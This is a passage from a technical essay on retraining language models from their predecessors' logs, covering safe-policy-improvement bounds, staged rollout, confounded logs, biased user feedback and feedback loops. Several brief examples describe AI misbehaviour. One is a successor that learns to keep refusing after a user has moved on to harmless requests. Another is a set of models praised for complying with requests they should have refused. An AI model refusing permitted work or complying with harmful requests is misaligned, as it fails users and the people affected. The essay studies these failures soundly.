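A developer who distrusts the training method can get the guarantee from a test instead. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a procedure that includes one. The developer sets a floor for average reward, such as the predecessor's level, and an error rate δ. The algorithm returns either a policy or "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy whose true average reward is below the floor is at most δ. The share of returned policies that are below the floor can still be higher than δ. If every candidate were below the floor, few would pass the test, but all of those that passed would be bad.

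The algorithm uses a fifth of the log to find a single candidate and the rest to test it once. It keeps the two parts separate because each test has its own chance of error. Testing two candidates on the same data can double the error rate, and after thousands of tests a bad candidate would probably pass by luck.

To run the test, the algorithm multiplies each logged return by its importance weight and calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average. The strictest version caps each weighted return at some value c and subtracts a term for the spread of the data and another equal to

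7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

for n test conversations. With c = 100, δ = 0.05 and 800 conversations, the second term alone is 1.08, more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. With 80,000 conversations it is 0.011. A lower cap reduces the term but also removes some of the credit that the candidate had earned. A successor that stays close to its predecessor needs no high cap, so it can pass with far less data.

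Gaps in coverage make this test stricter, because the weighted estimate gives a candidate no credit for actions that the predecessor never took. These gaps may cause the developer to reject a good model, but not to accept a bad one. The guarantee requires knowing the predecessor's probability for every logged action, and it assumes that users, their questions and their reactions stay the same. Thomas and colleagues warn that the guarantee is only approximate when these change.

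Stricter guarantees require more data. In a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, the strict version never changed the policy when given 50 runs of data but found an improvement when given 900. Versions that rely on approximations needed fewer runs but could exceed the stated error rate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a newer method that keeps the old policy unless it can certify a better one. The method's error rate stayed at or below 5% over more than 2,000 simulated repetitions. An ordinary learner did better than this method with 500 entries or fewer, but the cautious method did better with 1,000 or more.

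Thomas and colleagues also ran their algorithm repeatedly, much as a developer would over successive generations of a product. In each round they deployed the best policy accepted so far, logged its behavior, and tested another candidate. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original bound and shows that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds is at most kδ. With ten generations at 5% each, that chance could be as high as 50%. To keep it to 5% over all ten, a developer must test each generation at 0.5%, and the proof holds only if every test uses fresh data.

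### Copying the predecessor where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), builds the caution into the policy itself. It counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the successor gives that action the same probability as the predecessor, which serves as the baseline. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold. In a task of several steps, the algorithm then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats until the policy stops changing.

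Suppose the threshold for the ibuprofen log is 50 and the predecessor's probabilities were exactly 0.92 for the dose, 0.07 for asking and 0.01 for the chart. The chart keeps its 0.01 because it appeared only 10 times. The remaining 0.99 all goes to asking, which had 80% approval against 60% for the dose. Estimated approval rises from 61.7% to 80.1%. The chart's true value doesn't affect the size of the improvement, because the chart contributes the same amount to both models. If users had approved of only 70% of the questions, SPIBB would still ask, because it uses the averages unadjusted for actions above the threshold, whereas the pessimistic learner would have switched to the dose.

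Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the successor's true expected return is at least the predecessor's minus a slack ζ:

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/m) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ) ) − (estimated improvement)

Here m is the threshold, V the largest possible return, γ the factor that discounts later rewards, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. The proof requires a finite set of situations, a known baseline, and a log that the baseline produced. If the estimated improvement exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees an actual gain. Otherwise, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the successor may be somewhat worse.

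For the ibuprofen log, with a single step and δ = 0.05, the first term is 1.87. Subtracting the estimated improvement of 0.18 leaves a slack of 1.69. The reward only runs from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 50 guarantees nothing. Reducing the first term to 0.1 requires a threshold of about 17,500. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes fixing ζ and δ and then searching for the threshold they require. The threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of situations, because the logarithm contains 2^S.

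SPIBB did much better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Laroche and colleagues trained policies on 100,000 random logs from the grid, where the predecessor's performance was 0.4 and the best possible was 0.6. An ordinary learner improved average performance but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a large log, because some actions appeared only once or twice. With thresholds of 10 or 20, SPIBB mostly avoided such policies, even in the worst 1% of runs.

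The drawback is that the successor stays close to its predecessor. On random tasks with a poor predecessor, SPIBB learned less from small logs than ordinary methods did, because it kept copying a policy that was easy to beat. SPIBB also copies the predecessor's faults. Suppose again that the predecessor gave adult doses for children when the question came in Portuguese, and only 30 of the logged conversations were in Portuguese. Every action in those conversations falls below the threshold, so the successor copies the predecessor's whole policy for questions in Portuguese, including the adult doses.

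Even a fault that users noticed can survive. If all ten charts had drawn complaints, SPIBB would still link to the chart 1% of the time. Laroche and colleagues offer a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, which would drop the chart here. The variant has no proof of safety, although it was safer than the proven version in most of their experiments. They suggest that it may not be the better choice when data is collected over repeated rounds, because rare actions are then worth keeping. Five logs like this one would contain 50 charts, enough to bring that action up to the threshold. Dropping the chart after the first round would prevent those examples from being collected, and over many generations the logs can lose alternative actions in this way.

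Counting repeats is hard in a language model's logs, because the same conversation hardly ever occurs twice. In a version of SPIBB for neural networks, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby situations in a simulated flight task as partial repeats, based on the distance between them. For text, somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a question about a toddler is near a question about an adult. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that the existing guarantees largely concern fixed logs with small tables of situations. They extend the theory to neural networks that learn a model of their environment, but their learner collects new data as it trains.

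### What a harmless log proves about rare harm

Suppose the predecessor held one million independent conversations and none caused severe harm. If each conversation had probability p of causing severe harm, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^1,000,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 per million, so that is the 95% upper confidence bound on the predecessor's rate of severe harm.

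The bound on the successor's rate of harm depends on the importance weights, because that rate is the predecessor's with each harmful conversation multiplied by its weight. If no weight exceeds 100, the successor's rate is at most 100 times the predecessor's, so the bound is 3 per 10,000. The usual weighted estimate would not reflect this difference. It would be exactly zero whatever the weights, since the logs contain no harmful conversations to multiply. The successor's rate can reach the bound if all the harm comes from replies that it gives 100 times as often as the predecessor did.

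A developer needs about 300,000 harmless conversations to show that a perfect copy of the predecessor meets a limit of one severe harm per 100,000 conversations. For a successor with weights up to 100, the developer needs 30 million. Both figures assume that the log would have recorded any harm and that the conversations are independent. If the million conversations came from 10,000 people who each asked much the same thing a hundred times, they might provide little more evidence than 10,000 independent conversations, and the bounds would then be 3 per 10,000 for the predecessor and 3% for the successor.

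Guaranteeing that the successor is no worse is harder when the predecessor was careful, because the log contains no examples of the harm it avoided. Suppose a careless assistant gave doses for newborns and caused 200 recorded poisonings in a million conversations. Its log would show which questions and replies came before the poisonings. An assistant that sent every parent of a newborn to a doctor would have caused no poisonings, and its log would record that many parents disliked this. Training a successor on the parents' approval would encourage it to stop sending them to a doctor, and the log would contain no poisonings to show why it should continue.

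### Offline safe reinforcement learning

Offline safe reinforcement learning scores harm separately from reward. This score is called cost, and the developer can set a limit on it. The usual goal, as defined in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected total cost below the limit. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues treat this as a contest between reward and the cost constraint. They prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy if the underlying offline learner does, and they report high rewards within tight cost limits on a standard set of simulated tasks.

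A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so a limit of 0.01 per conversation allows one conversation in a hundred to have a cost of 1, or one in ten thousand to have a cost of 100. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires an expected cost of exactly zero. Since costs are never negative, a policy that meets this condition has no violations, with probability 1. That is a sensible target for training, but a finite log can't confirm that a policy has reached it, because even if all n logged conversations are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/n.

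These methods also need examples of harm, or a substitute for them. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) assumes a log with both safe and unsafe records. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) requires less detail, using comparisons of which of two segments is safer and safe or unsafe labels on a random sample of the logged records. Random sampling makes its statistical test exact for the log, whatever the distribution of the data. But if the predecessor was careful, nearly every label will be "safe". The successor's conversations also will not be a random sample from that log.

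*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies the setting closest to that of a careful predecessor, where the logs contain no unsafe examples, or at most 100 unsafe steps are supplied separately. The learner gets the missing information about dangers from a description of the safety rule in ordinary language. For the assistant, this might be "never give a dose for a child under three months". The description helps only with dangers that somebody thought to write down, and a developer's list may well omit one that the predecessor had been avoiding by habit.

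### Averages, disasters and staged release

Guarantees about average reward give little protection against disasters. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a disaster in one conversation out of 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.0001, far less than the slack in any of the guarantees above. Scoring each disaster as −1,000 would make disasters noticeable in the average, but would also raise V in the SPIBB formula from 1 to 1,000. The threshold grows with the square of V, so it would rise from 17,500 examples of each action to 17.5 billion. Laroche and colleagues call safety "an overloaded term" and confine their claims to errors that come from limited data.

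A separate limit on harm answers part of this objection, because it stops the developer from trading disasters against approval. The evidence that the successor meets the limit has to come from somewhere, though, and a staged rollout can supply it while exposing few people. Suppose the developer sends 1% of conversations to the successor and leaves the rest with the predecessor. With the bounds calculated above, the combined rate of harm is at most

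0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 300 ≈ 6 per million

compared with 300 per million for a full release. After a million conversations in total, the successor has held 10,000 of its own. If none caused harm, they establish a bound of 3 per 10,000 directly, which is as good as the bound from the predecessor's million. The developer can then double the successor's total at each harmless stage. Each stage adds n conversations at a rate of at most about 3/n, so the expected number of harms per stage stays at about three or fewer, as long as the bounds hold. Repeated checks also accumulate errors, as repeated tests do, so each stage needs a stricter confidence level than 95%.

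A staged rollout works only if harm shows up before the next stage begins. A developer who expands the release every hour would not learn in time about a dog that fell ill overnight, even if its owner complained the next day. A rollout limits how many conversations the successor has, but not how much damage it can do in one of them. An agent with write access to a hospital's dosing database could corrupt it in its first session. The developer has to withhold that kind of access, because even one failure in the first stage would be too many.

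## Theory: hidden causes and selective feedback in logs

The guarantees that a successor is no worse than its predecessor assume that the developer knows how likely the predecessor was to take each logged action in the recorded situation. Confounding by something the logs omit, such as the fact that the users who asked about ibuprofen were nurses, breaks that assumption. Pessimistic estimates give little protection against confounding, because they guard only against having too few records.

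### A log that reverses the truth

Suppose half the questions an assistant receives are easy and half are hard. Answering at once succeeds on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. Asking a clarifying question first succeeds on 95% and 60%, so it is better for both. The predecessor can tell them apart from files that users attach, and it answers 90% of the easy questions at once but only 10% of the hard ones. The log doesn't keep the files. For every 1,000 conversations it contains:

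| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Success rate in the log | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 450, of which 90% succeed | 50, of which 50% succeed | 86% | 70% |
| Ask first | 50, of which 95% succeed | 450, of which 60% succeed | 63.5% | 77.5% |

Answering looks better in the log because the predecessor mostly answered when the question was easy. The predecessor succeeded 74.75% of the time. A developer who trusts the log would expect a successor that always answers to succeed 86% of the time, but it would succeed only 70% of the time. With a million conversations, the pessimistic penalty on each average is about 0.002, far too small to change the choice. A successor that imitates the predecessor using the log without the files also does slightly worse than the predecessor. It can't tell which questions to answer at once, so it answers half of each kind and succeeds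 73.75% of the time.

Recording the difficulty corrects the estimate. The developer averages the success rates within each group, weighted by the groups' true shares, which gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for answering and 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% for asking. Importance weights give the same result if they use the right probabilities. Without the difficulty, the predecessor seems to answer half the time, so every answer gets a weight of 2 and the estimate for answering stays at 86%. With the difficulty, an answer to an easy question gets a weight of 1/0.9, an answer to a hard one gets a weight of 10, and the estimate falls to 70%. The developer could also get this result without recording the difficulty, by storing the probability, 0.9 or 0.1, with which the predecessor chose each action.

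*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) uses a well-known medical case of such a reversal as motivation. An observational study found 40–50% less coronary heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy. In the parallel randomized trial, heart disease rose so much among women on the therapy that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

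### When a model's log is free of confounding

Doctors notice things about patients that they never write down, so medical records are nearly always vulnerable to hidden causes. A language model's reply, by contrast, depends only on its input and the random draws that pick each token, so if the log keeps the whole input, no hidden fact about the user can have influenced the reply. A user's bad mood may lower the rating, but the model can't have reacted to a mood that left no trace in the text. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, call this condition natural for stateless systems, which carry nothing over from one exchange to the next.

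The random draws also help. If the predecessor answers a particular question immediately 90% of the time and otherwise asks for details, which reply a user gets is random, much as in an experiment. But the analyst still has to use the recorded context. Reducing each conversation to a topic label discards information about the question's difficulty, which brings the confounding back.

Jin and Syrgkanis limit their theorem to single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden state shapes later messages, to which the model then reacts. A developer can handle this by treating each reply as a separate action and everything before it as the context. The requirement is then what Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, call sequential ignorability: given the recorded history, the choice of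 each action carries no further information about how the possible actions would turn out. They consider it rare where people make the decisions, and note that even automated systems at technology companies depend on features that nobody logged. Several ordinary practices can break it for a chatbot:

- The log omits instructions. A hospital may tell the assistant in a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, to answer staff directly. Staff also ask clearer questions, so without the system prompt direct answers look better than they are.
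- The log omits memory, such as the notes that showed the predecessor who was a nurse.
- Software rewrites the prompt. In an experiment with 2,059 people, *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) used a version of the image generator DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote what people typed. A log of the typed words would lack the text that the image model received.
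- Somebody or something chooses the model. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of programmers whose choice of coding assistant depends on how difficult the project is, which also affects whether the assistant's repair works.
- A person overrides the model. If a pharmacist corrects a dose before the patient sees it, the log may pair the model's wrong dose with a good outcome. Hospital models raise a similar problem when their warnings lead doctors to prevent what the model predicted.
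- A filter removes records because of what happened. If it deletes conversations in which users report an overdose, high doses look harmless in the rest. The predecessor needn't have known anything about the outcome for this to mislead the successor.

### Long replies and long tasks

Importance weights for long replies are hard to use even when the log is complete. Multiplying hundreds of token weights produces a noisy result and compounds small errors in the probabilities. If the developer recomputes the predecessor's probabilities under slightly different settings and each token's weight comes out 1% too high, the weight of a 500-token reply will be about 145 times too large. A learned reward model, which predicts how good a reply is, avoids this multiplication but introduces errors of its own.

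The bias from hidden causes compounds in the same way when a task involves many decisions. Namkoong and colleagues show this with a case in which the actions have no effect. To adapt their case to a coding agent, suppose half of users have well-kept projects, which always end in success, and the other half have messy ones, which always fail. At each step the agent picks one of two useless tools, choosing tool A 59% of the time in well-kept projects and 41% of the time in messy ones. If sessions had only one step, 59% of those using A would succeed, against 41% of those using B. With ten steps, 97% of sessions that used A every time succeed, against 3% of those that used B every time. The true success rate of either strategy is 50%, and collecting more of these logs would not reveal it.

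### Imitating a predecessor that knew more

A hidden cause can also mislead a successor that copies the log without using rewards. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, and the log records the box and the prize but not what the expert knew. A sequence model, which predicts each item from those before it, learns from this log that an opened box always contains the prize. That is correct when the expert chooses, but when the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the chance of finding it is 50%. The model treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, an error that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

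The error can persist even when the model sees contrary results. In another of their examples there are five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best one plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator starts by playing machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If it counts its own choice as an expert's, Bayes' rule instead gives

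(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

so a loss makes the model more confident in the machine that lost. In two of the three sample runs that Ortega and colleagues print, the imitator settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs of a version that learned only from the results of its actions, it had moved mostly to the best machine by the end.

An assistant could make the same mistake if it were trained on logs that omitted notes its predecessor had seen, such as a note that a user was a nurse. When a user it knows nothing about asks about ibuprofen, the assistant might happen to produce a reply written for a professional. That reply is then part of its context, and such replies went to nurses in the logs, so the assistant would continue as if the user were a nurse.

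The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that carry no information about the hidden cause. Training a model to do this requires someone to supply the action the expert would have taken after the model's own choice. The log can't supply it, even if it contains every possible sequence, because a matching sequence may come from a case with a different hidden cause. A developer who still has the predecessor can query it, but it would respond as it did before only if it were given the missing notes. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the conversation reveals the hidden cause, for instance when the user mentions working on a ward. They also warn that retraining a model on data that includes its own text confirms its delusions.

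Removing information from the log causes self-delusion, but adding information can cause a different failure. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from video showing the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driving very well, but it then fails to brake for pedestrians. An identical model with the dashboard covered drives well. The paper calls the first model's error causal misidentification, or causal confusion, because the model treats an effect of braking as its cause.

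In driving experiments by Wang and others, a model that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't. When driving, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common case in which an imitator learns to repeat the previous action. A chatbot might learn to repeat refusals in the same way. If users who make one dangerous request usually make another, a successor can fit the log by refusing whenever it has just refused, and then keep refusing after the user has moved on to something harmless. Testing it on more of the predecessor's logs would miss the fault, because the pattern holds there too.

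de Haan and colleagues train a network that can act on any candidate set of causes, and then find the right set by querying the expert or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. Either way the developer needs more than the log. Imitation isn't the only method at risk: *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes robot experiments in which rewards learned from people's preferences showed the same confusion even with large numbers of comparisons. The problem is still open for robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each known instance has needed its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and that researchers disagree about whether to call it causal confusion or a mismatch between training and deployment.

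### Who rates, who stays and who has adapted

Feedback adds another selection effect, because most users never give any. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive although the estimated true quality was 83%. This gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The ratings would also fit a system that satisfied only 34% of users, if all users were equally likely to rate.

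If this tendency were the same after every action, the better action would still get the better ratings, but it may well differ. Suppose, as before, that answering at once satisfies 70% of users and asking first satisfies 77.5%. Suppose also that 2% of satisfied users leave a rating, as do 2% of users dissatisfied with an answer, but 10% of users annoyed by a clarifying question. Then 70% of the ratings for answers are positive, compared with 41% for clarifying questions. Recording the difficulty of each question would not remove this bias, because it comes from who leaves a rating.

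Morandi and Viswanathan tested a correction on simulated feedback, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model with rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond was off by 4 to 13 points, while similar models without that knowledge were off by 22 to 33. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating the priors from the feedback channel itself, but counts of thumbs up and down depend on both satisfaction and willingness to rate. A developer could separate the two by surveying a random sample of users, if enough of them replied.

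Users also react in the text of their next message, and several groups have tried to use this implicit feedback. *WildReward* (2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats from users who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. About 82% of the messages expressed no explicit feedback, 17% were negative, and around 1% were praise. Some users complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request.

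Praise is also a biased signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, both in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. On inspection, they found that some users were praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused. The study also suggests that refusals don't cause most complaints, since they made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

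Researchers disagree about how much complaints can teach a successor. When Liu and colleagues used complaints to write better training replies, the trained model improved on short test questions but not on long, complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the usual evaluation hides the benefit. In their tests on real complaints, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without seeing the complaint and 89% of the time with it, while a small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. These figures are rough, because the judge and human annotators agreed only weakly on whether a real complaint had been resolved. The study also tested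 revisions of single replies, not successors trained on them. Still, it makes a good case that complaints contain information a model lacks. Much of that information is personal, however, and a classifier judged only 47.9% of the complaints to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who wanted a recipe to be vegan had a fair complaint, but making every later recipe vegan would be a mistake.

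Users who give up leave few records. Suppose 50 people succeed with an assistant and hold 20 conversations each, while another 50 fail once and leave. The log has 1,050 conversations and a 95% success rate, though half the people got nothing useful. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and found that the most active users did more complex work with it and completed more tasks, even early on. Individual users changed little, and most of the change in overall use came from new users with different habits, so last year's log may come from a different population than today's users. They also found that WildChat greatly over-represents experienced heavy users, which limits how far studies based on it apply to ordinary customers.

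The remaining users have grown used to the predecessor. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that their ways of phrasing requests settled within a few sessions. Wordings a person used early recurred 5 to 50 times as often. People who tried more varied wordings at first also stayed longer, though the data can't show whether variety was the reason. When users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. A successor trained on prompts that people had adapted to its predecessor may therefore receive different prompts soon after release.

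### Bounding the effect of hidden causes

If a developer can't record the hidden cause, it may still be possible to limit how much it could matter. Kallus and Zhou assume a number Γ, at least 1, such that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given everything the predecessor knew) / (odds of the action given the log) ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no confounding. In the example with easy and hard questions, the log puts the odds of answering at 1 to 1, while the true odds were 9 to 1 for easy questions and 1 to 9 for hard ones, so Γ is 9. The developer then calculates the lowest and highest success rates that any hidden cause within the limit could produce. Because the predecessor took each action half the time, the calculation here only divides or multiplies the logged odds of success by Γ:

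| Assumed Γ | Always answering | Always asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 63.5% |
| 1.5 | 80–90% | 54–72% |
| 9 | 41–98% | 16–94% |

With Γ = 9, each range contains the true average for its action, but neither action is sure to beat the predecessor's 74.75%. A cautious developer would keep the predecessor and miss the improvement from asking first. With Γ = 1.5, the developer would wrongly conclude that always answering is sure to be better, and release a worse model. More data would not narrow the ranges.

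Kallus and Zhou choose the policy that compares best with a baseline in the worst case. They prove that the new policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, if the baseline is one of the candidates and Γ is large enough. In a case study built from the hormone data, policies learned in the usual way did harm, while theirs could improve on the baseline. But the analyst can't determine Γ from the log. One way to choose it is to leave out a recorded variable, such as age, see how much the odds change, and judge whether any unrecorded variable could matter more. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive exact formulas for the worst case, which simplify the calculation, but the analyst must still choose Γ.

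The ranges soon become too wide to be useful for tasks with many decisions, since a Γ of only 2 at each step is enough to produce the 97% and 3% in the useless-tools example. Namkoong and colleagues get informative bounds by assuming that the hidden cause affects a single known decision. They tested this on simulated sepsis patients, where unrecorded illnesses influenced whether doctors gave antibiotics on arrival but not the later treatment. They generated the data with Γ = 5. Their method showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound could show this only up to 1.75. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few records matched the policy being evaluated. A chatbot would fit their assumption if an unrecorded routing decision came first and the log contained everything that influenced the later replies.

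### Randomizing some of the log

Randomized logging removes the need to guess Γ. For a small share of conversations, the developer picks the action at random and records its probability, so no hidden cause can influence the choice. In the example, with 2,000 randomized conversations, half for each action, the developer would measure the 7.5-point advantage of asking first with a standard error of about two points. These conversations would succeed 73.75% of the time instead of the predecessor's 74.75%, which means about 20 more failures. That is acceptable if a failure means asking again, but not if a child gets the wrong dose. The developer can randomize only among actions already judged safe, but then learns nothing about the others.

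Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has sacrificed more to get such data. When a machine stops responding, software decides how many minutes to wait, from one to ten, before restarting it. A log of three-minute waits can't show whether the machine would have recovered in the fourth. *SAYER* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that an estimate of a new policy's performance based on an optimized policy's log was off by 9%, and that more data did not reduce the error. To get unbiased data, the service waited the full ten minutes in 35% of cases, which also showed what every shorter wait would have achieved. The paper's method assigns probabilities to these inferred outcomes so the service can learn more from each random choice.

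For language models, Jin and Syrgkanis need only a small randomized experiment, which they combine with replay. The experiment assigns models to users at random and yields a rule for scoring a reply in its context. The developer then runs each model again on stored contexts and scores the new replies with that rule. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replays are enough to estimate each model's value, provided that the experiment includes replies like those being scored. The proof therefore doesn't cover a successor that writes replies unlike any in the experiment. The ordinary log isn't necessary, though it can make the estimate more precise.

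In their test on news summaries with 2,000 ordinary log entries, methods that used the log chose better models than the experiment alone when there were 20 randomized ratings. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better. The confounded log on its own did nearly as well as the best method. The researchers created the confounding artificially, so this doesn't establish that confounding in real logs is equally harmless, but it shows that confounding doesn't always ruin a decision.

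Randomizing the model's action does not remove the bias that comes from who chooses to give feedback. If annoyed users rate clarifying questions five times as often as satisfied users do, they will do so in the randomized conversations too. To correct for this, the developer also has to choose at random which users' outcomes to check, and follow up with those who don't respond. A randomized comparison of two models can also give misleading results if both keep training on a shared log, because each then learns from the other's actions.

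## Simulations of models retrained on their own effects

A successor model can end up avoiding a good option even if its log includes every outcome and no hidden cause distorts the data. This can happen when the option does badly by chance in an early generation and each later model collects data only on the options it prefers. Researchers mostly study such long-run effects in simulations, where they can follow a model through many generations and then rerun the same period without retraining.

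### How alternatives vanish

Suppose a coding agent can repair a type of bug by patching the failing line, which works 60% of the time, or by rewriting the function, which works 70% of the time. Its log holds ten attempts at each. Rewriting has about a 15% chance of succeeding five times or fewer. If it succeeds five times and patching succeeds six times, a successor that always picks the method with the better record will patch, and its log will contain only patches. Patching's recorded success rate then moves toward 60%, while rewriting's stays at 50% because there are no new attempts. The agent returns to rewriting only if patching's rate falls below 50%. Even if the developer retrains after every attempt, the chance that no later model ever tries rewriting again is 1 − (0.4/0.6)³, or about 70%.

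An option that starts out lucky gets more trials, which correct its record, but one that starts out unlucky gets no more, so its record stays wrong. Across all possible outcomes of the ten attempts, patching has the better record in about 24% of logs. With 100 attempts at each method, patching still has the better record in about 6%, so a product that makes thousands of such choices would lose some good options in either case. Pessimistic scoring protects a single successor from flukes, but over many generations it can make this loss more likely, because it marks down whichever option has the fewest trials.

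A model can instead choose options in proportion to their records. This keeps alternatives in use for longer but doesn't guarantee that they survive. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved this for a simple model of police patrols in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Each day an officer draws a ball from an urn, and its color decides which of two regions, A or B, the officer visits. The officer puts the ball back and adds another of the same color if the visit uncovers a crime. The balls represent recorded crimes, so a region with more of them gets more patrols.

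Even if both regions have the same crime rate, the patrols may not end up evenly divided. With one ball of each color at the start, region A's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. With ten of each, its share ends up between about 39% and 61% two times out of three. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

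However, "eventually" can be a very long time. In this model, the number of balls for B grows roughly as the number for A raised to the power 1.1. The number for A would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion for B's share to rise from half the balls to nine in ten. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, the power is 2, and an urn that starts with ten balls of each color reaches the same split when it holds about 900 balls. The runaway effect is therefore a practical danger mainly when the options differ substantially. Ensign and colleagues built on an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac of drug policing in Oakland, in which PredPol, a commercial system, kept sending officers back to the same neighborhoods while its predictions diverged from the true crime rate.

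Crimes that residents report enter the record whether or not an officer was there, which weakens the feedback loop. If region A has a crime rate of 10% and region B has 20%, A should get a third of the patrols. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, it gets 27% if reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and 9% if reports have a tenth of the weight. They also show that a city can remove the loop by changing the data it feeds into the system. With importance weighting, each discovery counts in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol, so the expected additions to the data match the true crime rates. A chatbot developer could similarly collect complaints through a channel that doesn't depend on the model's outputs, but importance weighting would fail for any option that the model no longer used.

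### When retraining settles

In the policing model, patrols change which crimes are recorded but not how much crime there is. A deployed model can also change the outcomes themselves. If a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because it predicts that the customer will probably default, the higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and study what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that its predictions have changed.

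Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once the developer deploys that model. A predecessor's log is a sample from D(θ) for a single θ. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on this data:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one record and ℓ(z; θ′) is the loss, or error, of the model θ′ on it. Three quantities determine whether repeated retraining must settle:

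- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to shift the records to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A high γ means that the data determine the best parameters firmly.
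- β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when either the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and the successive models approach a single stable point, a model that does not change when retrained on its own log.

In a simple version of an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. After a forecast of 50%, heads comes up 70% of the time, so the next model forecasts 70%. That raises the chance to 74%, and later models forecast 74%, 74.8% and so on toward 75%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it results in a 75% chance of heads.

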